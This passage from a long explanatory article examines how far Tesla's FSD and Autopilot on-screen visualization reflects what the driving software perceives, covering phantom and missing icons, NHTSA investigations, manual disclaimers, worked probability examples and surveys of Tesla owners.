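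There may be exceptions. In 2025 he said that in a difficult situation the model could take longer, reason explicitly and then choose an action consistent with that reasoning. An intermediate output would then affect the driving directly. He did not say how often customers' cars do this, or whether any of that reasoning appears on the screen.

### Is the screen "decoupled" from the driving?

Some owners have concluded from the change in version 12 that the display is "decoupled", a leftover from the old software that is unrelated to how the car drives. The usual reply is that the display and the driving share features, so if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car will probably neither show him nor brake for him.

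The owners are right that the car doesn't use the picture to drive. If an engineer had deleted a pedestrian from the old list, the planner would have had no pedestrian to brake for, whereas deleting him from a side output has no effect on the driving. But the picture and the driving can still vary together if both depend on the same thing.

The table shows how one network could make the screen and the braking agree in some cases and disagree in others. In every row, a man is stepping into the road. Two of the network's features are the probability that a person is there and the probability that he is stepping out. The screen draws him if the first probability is at least 0.5. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared multiplied by both probabilities. All the values are invented, and the features in a real network don't have such neat meanings.

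| What the cameras see | Person present | Stepping out | On the screen | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear view of him | 0.90 | 0.90 | Icon | 4.9 m/s² |
| A clear view, but an ambiguous posture | 0.90 | 0.10 | Icon | 0.5 m/s² |
| Half of him, behind a van | 0.40 | 0.90 | Nothing | 2.2 m/s² |
| Mostly glare | 0.05 | 0.40 | Nothing | 0.1 m/s² |

The first and last rows support the reply to the owners because in both, the picture and the driving succeed or fail together. In the other two rows, the screen misleads the driver even though every number came from the same network.

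The reply also holds only if the icons came from the driving network, which Tesla has not confirmed. Elluswamy's talks about end-to-end driving cover what engineers can extract from the network, but they don't explain what fed the owner's display. Tesla's reference to the old display's "separate model signals" hints that it may have kept a separate perception network running for the screen.

If separate networks drew the picture and drove the car, both would still use the same cameras, so glare that hid a cyclist from one would probably hide the cyclist from the other. But a mistake that arose inside the driving network might not appear on the screen. The case for a connection between the picture and the driving is stronger in v15, where both models use features from one encoder.

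Not a Tesla App says the display doesn't exactly match what the car detects and uses, but that Tesla keeps the two close so drivers understand what the car can see. That description dates from FSD Beta in 2022, when the planner still used a list, so it can't establish whether the same is true of version 12.

Records from a large number of drives could show whether a missing icon predicts a driving failure. Suppose Teslas pass 10,000 pedestrians at crossings, the screen fails to draw 200 of them, and the car fails to respond properly to 50. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, both would happen with the same pedestrian about once. If that happened 20 times, the car would fail with 10% of the pedestrians missing from the screen, compared with 0.5% of all pedestrians, and a missing icon would be well worth a driver's attention. Even then, 30 of the 50 driving failures would happen with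 the pedestrian correctly drawn. Tesla has the fleet to make this comparison but has not published one.

### Four combinations on the road

The car usually acts on the objects its screen shows. For example, according to Tesla, when traffic ahead slows down, FSD displays blue arrows in the driving lane and slows the car to keep its distance.

Even in this case, the picture may not show why the car is acting. Elluswamy played a recording in which a car ahead lost control on a highway, hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began braking, at about 4 metres per second squared, while the other car was still heading for the barrier and away from the Tesla's path. Icons would have shown something much like an ordinary lane change, and a driver relying on them might have thought the braking was a mistake and pressed the accelerator.

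In the December 2019 preview, the screen showed red lights that the car did not act on, which is the clearest case of such a mismatch. Electrek called the preview "just a visualization". With FSD engaged, the same mismatch would be a fault, and more dangerous, because the driver has good reason to expect the car to stop for a red light it displays.

The car can also act on something the screen does not draw, as FSD Beta once did with speed bumps. Elluswamy's favourite examples of subtle driving involve birds. In one recording, a Tesla on FSD waits for some chickens to cross the road, including a straggler well behind the rest. In another, an empty Tesla on Summon backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. He said the two situations differ in small cues, such as how the birds' legs are moving, and that the old approach would have needed a "chicken leg detector".

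He did not say what the screens showed during these drives. But even a perfect chicken icon would not have shown the movement that made the car wait. A driver who saw a road that looked clear on her screen might have pressed the accelerator and hit the last chicken.

In the remaining case, the screen doesn't draw the object and the car doesn't respond to it. The driver can only notice the omission by comparing the screen with the road, and the cameras are most likely to miss something when she also sees badly, such as in low sun or fog.

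### What federal investigators have found

The best official evidence of objects that FSD failed to perceive comes from an investigation into crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA opened in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

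Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, it failed to detect these conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than it knows about, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made them hard to identify.

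These findings concern perception and warnings, and NHTSA does not describe what the visualization showed before any of the crashes. If the visualization used the same detections that FSD used to drive, a vehicle that FSD lost track of would have vanished from the screen, and one that it never detected would not have appeared. An attentive driver might notice an icon vanishing but is much less likely to notice that one never appeared.

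The display comes up in an investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025 into how FSD handles red lights and into FSD entering opposing lanes. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 18 complaints and one media report about red lights. These reports allege that the car did not stay stopped, did not stop fully, or did not "accurately detect and display the correct traffic signal state".

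The 18 complaints cover all three kinds of failure, and the agency does not say how many mention the display. It also treats detecting and displaying a light as one step, so a complaint that mentions the display could describe a car that detected the light incorrectly, or one that detected it correctly but displayed it incorrectly.

Some of the cars came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, though it may have stopped for another reason, so the error in these incidents may have come after the stop. The software could have stopped detecting the light, applied another lane's green light to its own lane, or moved off despite detecting the red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or signals caused the same error each time.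 NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

Drivers describe these failures as failures to see. One owner told NHTSA that dashcam footage confirmed that FSD had failed to recognise a red light and steered onto the wrong path with the family in the car. A Houston driver quoted by TribLive complained that FSD was "not recognizing traffic signals" and was running red lights and stopping at green ones. Both drivers may be right, but a dashcam records only the road, so the footage would look the same after any of the faults in this table.

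| Fault | What the driving software registered | What the screen showed | Could the screen have warned the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed the light | No light | No light | Yes, by the gap |
| It misread the light | Green | Green | Yes, by the wrong colour |
| It misread the light, but a separate display network did not | Green | Red | No |
| It read the light and drove on | Red | Red | No, unless the drawn path ran through the junction |

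NHTSA has asked Tesla for information that would distinguish these faults. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), dated 3 December, came after complaints had risen to 62. For every crash, it requires a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla must list separately what the software perceived and whether that was correct, what it showed the driver, what it planned to do, and how it informed the driver of that plan. The agency also wants any recordings of the centre display and an explanation of conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans.

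In the letter, NHTSA treats poor communication with the driver as a possible defect in its own right, including cases in which FSD failed to give "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" indications of what it was about to do. The agency also asks for any research Tesla has done on how drivers respond, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. These are still allegations, and NHTSA has not concluded that a defect exists.

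Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. They could contain the first official second-by-second comparison of the screen with the driving software's records. Owners may never see it, since Tesla asked to keep parts of what it submitted about Summon secret permanently.

### What Tesla tells drivers not to infer

Tesla's main disclaimer about the display, in the Model Y manual, is that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of the objects, road markings, signals and other variables that FSD takes into account. The wording was the same in March and July 2026, though Tesla renamed other parts of the manual during that time.

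That warning covers only one kind of mismatch, in which the car acts on something the screen leaves out. This is the more comforting kind, because it implies that the software detects more than the screen shows. The manual gives no similar warning about the objects the screen draws. Tesla gave one in 2019, when it wrote that the car would not stop for the traffic lights in the preview.

Tesla separately warns drivers never to "make assumptions and predict when and where" FSD will stop at a junction or continue through it, and adds that the system's behaviour may appear inconsistent. By this advice, a driver who sees a red light on the screen should not assume that the car will stop for it.

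The advice is sound but difficult to follow. A supervisor needs some idea of what the car will do, because she may be too late if she waits until it has entered the junction. In its letter, NHTSA starts from the opposite assumption, that the system should indicate its plans well enough for the driver to supervise it safely.

In the March 2026 edition of its manual, Tesla said that FSD would display a message on the touchscreen when it took an action such as changing lanes on a highway. The July edition no longer mentions these messages, though that does not prove that Tesla removed them from the cars.

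In an older manual, the 2022 edition for the Model Y, Tesla was blunter about objects missing from the screen: "Never rely on the touchscreen to determine if a vehicle is present". Like the blind-spot warning for the Model S, this applies whichever network feeds the display, because the driver has to look at the road directly.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not always detect pedestrians or react to them appropriately. It also says that the absence of a warning from the driver monitoring system doesn't make it safe for a driver to stop paying attention. That system can fail to notice that she has looked away, so a driver who has been watching the screen for several seconds without hearing a chime should not assume that she has been supervising the car.

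## What flickering, phantom and missing objects reveal

Tesla tells drivers not to rely on the display, but owners still draw conclusions from it, and many have posted the videos that convinced them. Some videos show a real failure of perception. Others show an error in how the display rendered the scene, or software that was nearly right about something very odd.

### Cars that jitter

Around the start of 2017, Tesla sent the first version of Enhanced Autopilot to most of its newer, eight-camera cars. Owners soon complained that the instrument panel showed the car ahead with a lag and that the lane lines swayed. Tesla replied that it knew of the bug and was working on a fix, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s new Enhanced Autopilot has a known bug causing wobbly road lines*. Electrek treated the wobble as a display fault because it didn't appear to affect the driving.

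In the Tesla Motors Club forum post *Is there any official information on why nearby cars jump around*, an engineer suspected that the icons jumped because distance estimates from the cameras and ultrasonic sensors were noisy. Cars directly ahead looked much steadier, which the engineer attributed to the forward radar that Teslas then had. If this is right, a jittering icon showed real uncertainty about where the neighbouring car was.

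The engineer also wondered why Tesla didn't smooth the noise away, and suggested that smoothing would make the icons lag. Suppose a simple filter moves the icon only a tenth of the way towards each new position estimate, 36 times a second. If the errors in successive estimates are unrelated, a typical jitter of one metre shrinks to about 23 centimetres. But the icon trails a moving car by a quarter of a second, so a car overtaking 10 metres a second faster than the Tesla would appear 2.5 metres behind its true position. The engineer warned that such a lag could be dangerous for a driver who used the display to decide when to change lanes.

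In October 2024, owners with FSD 12.5.6 noticed that the cars on their screens had stopped jumping and rotating. Elluswamy explained on X, "Because we fixed a four year old bug in the rendering!" (Klender, *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization*, 2024). Owners could easily have mistaken this rendering fix for an improvement in perception.

Elluswamy's answer doesn't explain every case. A bug that was four years old in 2024 can't have caused the wobble of 2017, or the flickering boxes in the data green extracted in 2018, which no graphics software had processed. Both explanations have been right at different times, and the icons look the same in either case.

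Owners often notice jitter while waiting in traffic, as Electrek's editor did in 2018. Because the Tesla is stationary, its behaviour gives no clue to what the jitter means. If a neighbouring car twitches on the display while the Tesla is moving, the driver can at least feel whether the Tesla swerves or brakes in response. Even smooth driving would not prove that the estimates were steady, because the planner may filter out noise that the display leaves in.

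Sometimes an icon blinks because the real object does. Owners have seen the two alternating red lamps at some railway crossings displayed as ordinary traffic lights, side by side, that appear and disappear in turn. The visualization matches the lamps' timing but shows the wrong type of signal.

### Ghosts in the cemetery

The most popular phantom objects are pedestrians in cemeteries. In 2021 a driver posted a TikTok video in which a Tesla seemed to mistake a vase of flowers beside a grave for a person. The video got 23 million views, according to Gizmodo's *Apparently Some of You Need a Halloween Reminder*. The same year, a YouTuber drove her Model 3 through Greenwood Cemetery in Orlando, Florida. Her screen showed several pedestrians, a motorcyclist, a cyclist and two dogs, although the road was empty, according to CleanTechnica (2022).

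Evan Era, a TikTok performer, repeated the stunt at night just before Halloween in 2025. On the display, a figure appeared beside his car, vanished and came back several times, and another seemed to walk a few feet in front of it. His camera showed a large rectangular headstone at the spot, facing the car, and what looked like another turned edge-on, according to InsideEVs' *‘I Was NOT Expecting This To Work’*.

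Era's alarm was at least partly a performance. Gizmodo found that he had used the same idea earlier that season in a sponsored video for Halloween decorations. A joke hidden in the software for cars driving through cemeteries, which CleanTechnica's editor suggested, is an unlikely explanation for Tesla's display. Tesla does hide jokes in its cars, but a rival company's car, the Li L9 from China's Li Auto, has also displayed invisible pedestrians and cyclists near a graveyard. Li Auto blamed the limits of current sensor recognition.

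Misclassification is the better explanation for the figures that appear in cemeteries. Jalopnik's *Your Tesla Can't See Ghosts, It Just Doesn't Recognize Tomb Stones* quotes the fact-checking site Snopes, which concluded that the software may interpret a tombstone as a person. A headstone is upright and can be about as tall as a person, and a network's training data includes few roads that run between rows of them. Sam Abuelsamid, an expert on automated driving, told The Verge that cameras only collect reflected light, so the software has to infer both what an object is and where it is. Carscoops thinks this is why the figures appear so briefly. They would also appear briefly if the software's confidence that it had detected a person fluctuated around the threshold for drawing one.

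Green's recordings from Paris make the headstone theory more plausible because they include a poster that Autopilot listed as a pedestrian. But nobody has traced each cemetery figure to an object, and headstones are a less obvious explanation for the motorcyclist and dogs in Orlando. If a figure reappeared at the same stone on a second drive and moved when the stone's outline changed, the stone would be the likely cause.

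When the display shows a person who isn't there, the car has probably made a false detection. Gizmodo considers this a better error than mistaking a person for an object. Lowering the threshold for detecting pedestrians produces more phantoms but misses fewer people. But false detections can also make a car brake suddenly, a fault that owners call phantom braking. Carscoops notes that this can get the car hit from behind. Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars because of the fault in 2021.

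The cemetery videos are weak evidence about phantom braking. The cars were moving slowly, often past figures at the side of the road, and the reports don't describe any car stopping for one. A phantom in the car's path at highway speed would be a much better reason to expect braking.

### The moon and the truck full of traffic lights

In July 2021, Jordan Nelson posted a video of his Tesla's screen repeatedly drawing a yellow traffic light where a low, yellowish moon hung over the road. He wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*.

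The full moon looks about as large as a 30-centimetre traffic lamp 34 metres away, roughly half a degree across. In a single image, a yellow disc of that size could be either, but the car's movement helps distinguish them. At 50 km/h, a real lamp would look twice as large after little more than a second, while the moon would stay the same size. If the network gave too little weight to earlier frames, it could keep detecting a new light at the same distance ahead, which is roughly what Nelson's screen showed.

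The icon supports Nelson's view that the software mistook the moon for a traffic light. His claim that the car slowed for it rests on what he felt, and SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* points out that the speed on the screen doesn't appear to change. Still, Tesla had designed Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to slow for every light, even a green one, so a car with that feature on might well have tried to slow for the moon. Levin writes in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that other owners have reported cars misreading billboards and Burger King signs.

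Another video from the same year shows a Model 3 on Autopilot at about 80 mph (130 km/h) behind a truck. The view through the windscreen shows that the truck is carrying three real traffic lights. On the car's screen, a stream of traffic lights comes out of the back of the truck and flies over the Tesla. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* compares the effect to a rhythm game.

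Jalopnik concluded that the truckload of traffic lights had confused the computer. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a short blog post, says that the software was partly right, because the lights existed. The software probably made the mistake of assuming that traffic lights don't move. At 130 km/h and 36 frames a second, a vehicle travels about a metre between frames, so each point where the software placed a light fell another metre behind the truck with every frame. The real light, still on the truck, no longer matched its icon, so the software created a new one.

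Better cameras would not have prevented the stream of traffic-light icons, since the network had detected the lights on the truck. The software needed to allow for traffic lights that move. As far as Jalopnik reports, the car did not stop in response.

The display can also invent pieces of road. Perry's *Tesla Not Showing Other Cars and Vehicle Visualizations are Missing* describes early versions that added a parallel two-lane road where the cameras couldn't see, or continued an even curve until it became a roundabout. These guesses were often correct because many roads follow familiar patterns. A driver who checks only whether the picture looks sensible won't catch the wrong ones.

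### Objects that never appear

After a Tesla in Florida hit a stopped highway patrol car, Tesla owner Henry Farkas proposes a test in *Tesla's solution to the problem of blaming Autopilot*. He tells readers to engage Autopilot on a street with painted lanes and watch the screen as they pass parked cars. Most of the cars, he says, won't appear. He infers that ordinary Autopilot doesn't see parked vehicles, and that this is why Teslas had hit a series of stopped emergency vehicles.

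His experiment shows only that the display leaves out most parked cars. Autopilot keeps to its lane and doesn't need to respond to a car parked outside it, so Tesla may have chosen not to draw such cars. The patrol cars he was worried about are different because they stick out into the lane. The crashes are better evidence that Autopilot handled stopped vehicles badly, though they don't show why. Farkas noticed that FSD Beta 9.2 did draw parked cars, but that version also had new driving software, so the comparison doesn't show whether Autopilot had failed to detect parked cars or Tesla had chosen not to draw them.

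Although his inference was faulty, his practical advice was right regardless of what Autopilot had detected. He wanted drivers to watch the road and move over for flashing lights themselves.

Icons can also be missing for reasons unrelated to any single object. Besides older software and a preview setting left off, Perry lists an expired FSD trial and unfinished camera calibration. A new car, or one with a new windscreen, usually needs 20 to 25 miles of driving to calibrate its cameras, but can need 100. These causes remove whole types of object, or everything, on every drive, so they don't explain well why one cyclist disappears while others stay.

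### Lorries on the railway

Some objects appear on the screen as something else. In a TikTok video apparently filmed outside Zurich, a Tesla followed a white horse-drawn carriage. Tangermann's *Tesla Mistakes Horse and Buggy for Murderous Semi Truck* reports that the image on the car's screen changed from a van with a pedestrian behind it to an articulated lorry driving backwards, among other errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 398* lists the case as a misidentification by Autopilot.

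That description is fair. The screen never showed a carriage because there was no carriage icon, but that alone would have produced one steady substitute, like the small box truck that stood in for an Amish carriage in Pennsylvania. The changes suggest that the estimate itself was shifting. Even so, a lorry driving backwards may mean that the software had the carriage's movement right but confused its front and back. The movement matters more for keeping a safe distance.

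Teslas' near-collisions with trains are harder to explain. The display has drawn freight wagons as lorries, but that mistake wouldn't by itself explain why a car failed to stop, because a row of lorries across the road is also a reason to stop. If the planner had received exactly what the screen showed, the car should have braked.

The lights and gates offer a more plausible link. In the United States, a flashing red traffic signal means stop, then go when the way is clear, while flashing lights at a railway crossing mean stop and stay stopped. A car that treated the crossing lights as a traffic signal might slow, find a gap and go. This would fit the near miss with a train on FSD v14.3.7 in August 2026. Lambert reports that the car approached the flashing lights at 9 mph (14 km/h), slowed, then began to cross as the train arrived, and the driver, a car journalist named Lei Xing, braked.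 Nobody has shown that confusing the two signals caused the near miss, and the car might have slowed only because the crossing was bumpy.

Teslas have also driven through railroad crossing gates. In March 2026, a Model 3 near West Covina, California, drove through a lowered crossing arm at 23 mph (37 km/h). The driver seems to have braked at about the moment of impact, according to Electrek (2026), which described FSD as failing to detect the barriers. A month later, a Texas owner named Brown went through a gate just ahead of a train. Electrek (2026) reported that his touchscreen displayed a message only after he had stopped on the far side. The message was a request for feedback on why Autopilot had disengaged, not a warning.

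Neither account says whether the screen showed the gate beforehand. If the display had no icon for gates, as owners complained in 2025, Brown could not have known from an empty crossing on the screen whether the car had detected the gate.

Politicians have described the failures as failures of recognition. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office argued that buyers would expect a system called Full Self-Driving to recognise the flashing signals of an oncoming train. Buyers may expect that, but the videos can't show which step failed. According to Lambert, NBC News has counted more than 40 accounts of trouble at rail crossings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that NBC had earlier interviewed six drivers, four of whom supplied videos, and found seven more videos online. These counts show that the problem recurs but not how often, since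 few people post videos of a Tesla stopping correctly for a train. NHTSA now includes crossings in its investigation of traffic violations and has asked Tesla to identify every incident at a crossing.

### A ride with the Dawn Project

The best-known list of errors on the display comes from Dan O'Dowd, a software billionaire who opposes FSD. He founded the Dawn Project to ban software it considers unsafe from systems that lives depend on, and he has run for office opposing Musk's self-driving programme. The group bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times urging Tesla to disable FSD, according to Teslarati's *Vocal Tesla critic targets Full Self Driving in New York Times ad*. In 2024 it paid for a Super Bowl advertisement showing its own tests, including one in which a Tesla hit a child-sized mannequin crossing from a school bus. Musk replied that the advertisement would make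 more people aware that a Tesla can drive itself, as the Santa Barbara Independent reported.

Miles Klee, a reporter for Rolling Stone, rode in O'Dowd's Model 3 with Arthur Maltin, who works for a public relations firm that represents the group. Maltin said the display looked impressive until you compared it with the street. He pointed to two women whom the screen showed as one person. Cars on the screen would "sort of appear and disappear", he said, and parked cars moved around. Tangermann's *If You Pay Attention to Tesla’s FSD Map on the Dashboard* adds that Maltin had to intervene several times. The car almost hit a recycling bin and a plastic bollard, and it ran a stop sign on a highway slip road.

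Maltin had a motive to find faults, and an ordinary ride might have produced fewer. But Klee was in the car, and owners with no connection to the campaign have reported the same kinds of errors. Maltin blamed the errors on Tesla's decision to rely on cameras without lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but that conclusion is more open to question.

Lidar would probably help with parked cars that drift on the display, since a camera has to estimate their distance. But the ride seems to have taken place in 2024, the year Tesla fixed its rendering bug, so that bug may have caused some of the drift.

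The display may have shown one woman instead of two because of a routine step called non-maximum suppression. A detector often proposes several boxes for one person, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Suppose one woman is partly behind the other. Their boxes are equally tall and 60 pixels wide, and one sits 15 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 45 pixels of a combined width of 75, an overlap of 60%. With a cut-off of 50%, the software deletes one woman's box. Many detectors work this way, though Tesla hasn't said whether the one behind its display did. The error would matter little while the women stayed together, because a car that yields to one yields to both, but it could matter a great deal if one of them stepped into the road alone.

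Tangermann doesn't say whether the screen showed the bin or the bollard, the two objects a supervising driver would most want to know about. There were errors in both the display and the driving on the same ride, which is some reason to distrust the car, but it doesn't establish that watching the display would have warned anyone about the bollard.

Maltin also said that in low sun, the car sometimes showed a big red warning on the screen with a request to take over. Such a message is a much more direct sign of trouble than a flickering icon. But in 2024 Tesla made one of its visibility warnings easier to miss by changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which the agency asks Tesla to explain the change.

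### From a good picture to a good driver

Other owners see a full, steady picture and conclude that the car is competent. In 2020, Electrek's *Watch Tesla’s cool new Autopilot pedestrian animation in latest update* argued that if Tesla could render the surroundings accurately, its computer vision must be detecting them accurately. Tesla had given moving legs to the pedestrians on the display, which had previously looked like chess pieces sliding across a board.

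If the display repeatedly shows ten pedestrians in the right places, the car is almost certainly detecting them. Their moving legs are weaker evidence, because an artist can animate a walking figure without any change to the cameras or the network. Electrek invited readers to send in impressive visualizations, and TikTok rewards frightening ones, so neither collection shows how often the display is right.

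Even perfect detection would not determine what the car does next. Reality View also generates the scenery, as Nedelea notes, which makes it easier to judge the car's driving by the picture. But a convincing row of trees is very little evidence of whether the car will give way to a cyclist. How much reassurance the cyclist's own icon should provide depends on data.

### How much an icon tells

Suppose Teslas on FSD have a million encounters with other road users and obstacles, and mishandle 100 of them. In half of those failures, the object is missing from the screen. It is also missing in 1% of the encounters that the cars handle properly. These figures are invented.

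| | Missing from the screen | Drawn on the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car mishandles the encounter | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Car handles it properly | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,049 | 989,951 | 1,000,000 |

Before looking at the screen, a driver faces a 100 in a million, or 0.01%, risk of a failure. If the object is missing from the screen, the risk is 50 in 10,049, or about 0.5%. That is about 50 times higher, so a missing icon is worth heeding, but it is a false alarm 99.5% of the time. A driver who took over at every missing icon would do so about 200 times for each failure she caught.

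If the object is on the screen, the risk is 50 in 989,951, or about 0.005%, which is half the overall risk. But those 50 cases are half of all failures, so a driver who relaxes whenever she sees an icon will be relaxed when they happen.

At 200 encounters an hour, a driver would see a missing icon roughly every half hour and meet a failure about once in 50 hours. In those 50 hours she would see around 100 missing icons, nearly all of them harmless, and there would be only an even chance that the failure came with one. She would wrongly conclude from experience that missing icons mean nothing, and she would need far more than 50 hours of driving to discover the mistake.

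The result depends heavily on how often icons go missing when nothing is wrong. The next table changes only that rate.

| Icon missing when the car does well | Missing icons per million encounters | Risk when the icon is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,050 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 10,049 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100,040 | 0.05% |

With the most reliable display, one missing icon in 21 would precede a failure, so taking over each time might be reasonable. With the least reliable, it would be one in 2,000. The parked cars that Farkas watched are a more extreme case. If nine in ten parked cars never appear, a missing one raises the risk by at most about 11%, even if every car that Autopilot mishandles is missing from the screen.

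How much a drawn icon should reassure a driver depends mostly on a different rate, the share of failures in which the object is missing from the screen. If that share were 90% instead of 50%, only ten failures in the million would happen with the object on screen, and the risk when an icon is shown would be about a tenth of the overall risk.

Three rates would therefore have to come from real drives: how often the car mishandles an encounter, how often the object is missing from the display when it does, and how often the object is missing when the car handles the encounter properly. The count would also need a rule for how early an icon must vanish, because one that vanishes a tenth of a second before impact would be recorded as missing but give the driver no useful warning. Flicker and phantom objects would need separate counts, and phantoms would have to be compared with a different kind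 of failure, such as braking for nothing.

Tesla may already have produced part of this. In July 2026, NHTSA asked it to provide, by 12 August, simulated recreations of what the screen would have shown just before and during each low-visibility crash with FSD engaged, and renderings of the car's planned path. Those recreations could show how often the object was missing from the screen before a crash, but NHTSA knew of only nine such crashes. If the vehicle ahead was missing in five of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%.

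Crashes are also a skewed sample of failures, and a fair count would include near misses. If some drivers notice a missing icon and brake in time, a study of crashes alone leaves them out and makes the display look less useful than it was.

In the letter, NHTSA doesn't request the same recreations for ordinary drives, so the letter can't show how often icons go missing on them. NHTSA does ask for complete counts for the software that detects poor visibility: how often it raised an alarm correctly, raised one falsely, correctly raised none, and failed to raise one when it should have. These are the same four categories as in the first table, applied to a different warning.

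## What studies of Tesla owners say about the display

Researchers have surveyed Tesla owners, interviewed them at length and lent a Tesla to people who normally drove other cars. They asked mostly about trust and safety. The only direct question about the display comes from a 2016 survey, and the rest of the evidence is remarks drivers made while explaining something else.

### A useful display and a trusted car

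In April and May 2016, Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo ran an online survey through owners' forums and social media. *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) reports the results for the 121 Tesla owners who completed it. Almost all were men, more than half called themselves expert computer users, and 109 had used Autopilot. The newest software version listed in the survey was 7.1, whose display showed cars, trucks and motorcycles around the front of the car.

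Autopilot users rated their trust in the system at 4.02 out of 5 on average, and remembered their trust when they first used it as 2.83. About 62% had seen Autopilot do something unexpected at least once, and these drivers trusted it less than the others. But they also remembered trusting it less at the start, so these incidents may not explain the difference.

When Dikmen asked drivers how useful the Autopilot display was, their average answer was about 4 out of 5, or "very useful". Drivers who found it more useful also tended to trust Autopilot more. The correlation was 0.40, so the display ratings account for about 16% of the variation in trust.

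Some of that overlap comes from how often people used Autopilot. Frequent users trusted it more (a correlation of 0.52) and also found the display more useful (0.28). The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives:

(0.40 − 0.52 × 0.28) ÷ √((1 − 0.52²) × (1 − 0.28²)) ≈ 0.31

A modest link therefore remains even after allowing for how often drivers used Autopilot.

The survey can't show which came first. Dikmen suggests that drivers may have come to trust Autopilot because they could see it detecting other cars. But owners who already trusted the car may have liked its display too. Dikmen also points out that an appropriate level of trust matters more than a high one, and that more research was needed on how drivers used the display.

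The drivers described 91 unexpected events, about three quarters of which involved trouble detecting lanes. The instrument panel drew the car's lane, so a missing or crooked line could have given some warning. Dikmen asked about the road, the car's behaviour and what the driver did next, but not about the panel. Drivers who had experienced a failure rated the display about as useful as those who hadn't. The ratings might have differed if the display had regularly warned or misled drivers, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

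### Four papers from one set of interviews

A team at Delft University of Technology collected much more detailed accounts by interviewing 103 drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for 78 minutes on average. The team recruited them through Reddit, Discord, Tesla forums and similar places. 91% of the drivers were men and 30% were engineers. Most had both Autopilot and FSD Beta. On average, the drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for eight.

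*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined how drivers' attention changed as they got used to the systems. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) analysed why drivers took over. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) studied trust and feelings of safety. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) searched 99 of the transcripts for evidence about meaningful human control, the principle that people should stay morally responsible for what an automated system does. One condition for such control is that the system responds to people's reasons, for example by braking when the driver thinks it should.

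| Paper | Main result on trust or use | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhoff and colleagues | Drivers grew complacent with Autopilot, while FSD Beta needed constant supervision | Drivers quoted on looking away do not mention it |
| Nordhoff and De Winter | Drivers took over when they expected a failure or disliked what the car was doing | Two drivers describe things it did not draw |
| Nordhoff and Hagenzieker | 93% trusted Autopilot and 42% trusted FSD Beta | It reassured some drivers and distracted others |
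| Suryana and colleagues | In all 37 cases where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted, but in 13 such cases they felt safe | No finding on the visualization |

Because all four papers use the same interviews, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

None of the interviewers' 35 listed questions mentioned the display, so the papers can't show what share of drivers used it. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker counted how often certain themes came up near words about trust, and found nine cases for transparency, compared with 172 for software updates. But their search terms for transparency were words such as "visibility" and "transparent", and did not include "screen" or "display". The two remarks about the screen that they quote as examples of transparency contain none of the terms, so the count is a poor guide to how often drivers talked about the display.

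During the interviews, FSD Beta was at version 10, and Tesla redesigned the on-screen vehicles partway through, in May 2022. The planner and the display still used the same list of objects, so these drivers had better reason than owners since version 12 to treat the display as a guide to how the car drives.

### Checking the screen for confirmation

One driver felt safer because the screen showed what the car perceived, which gave the driver confidence in "knowing exactly what it is seeing". Another trusted version 10 of FSD Beta more than version 9 because it showed so much more. These are the clearest statements in the interviews that the display increased trust. But the first driver overstated how exactly the display matched the car's perception, since in 2022 the software could already detect emergency vehicles that the display had no icons for.

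The papers use the same driver numbers, so readers can look up these two drivers' other comments. Suryana and colleagues report that the driver who felt safer because of the screen said they braked if the car was not slowing soon enough for a stop sign. The driver who preferred version 10 gave up on an update if it did something really bad a few times on the same stretch of road, then tried again with the next one. After the car once took a motorway exit by mistake, this driver drove manually for the rest of that trip. Both drivers said the display made them feel better about the system, but they described deciding when to use the system based on how the car drove.

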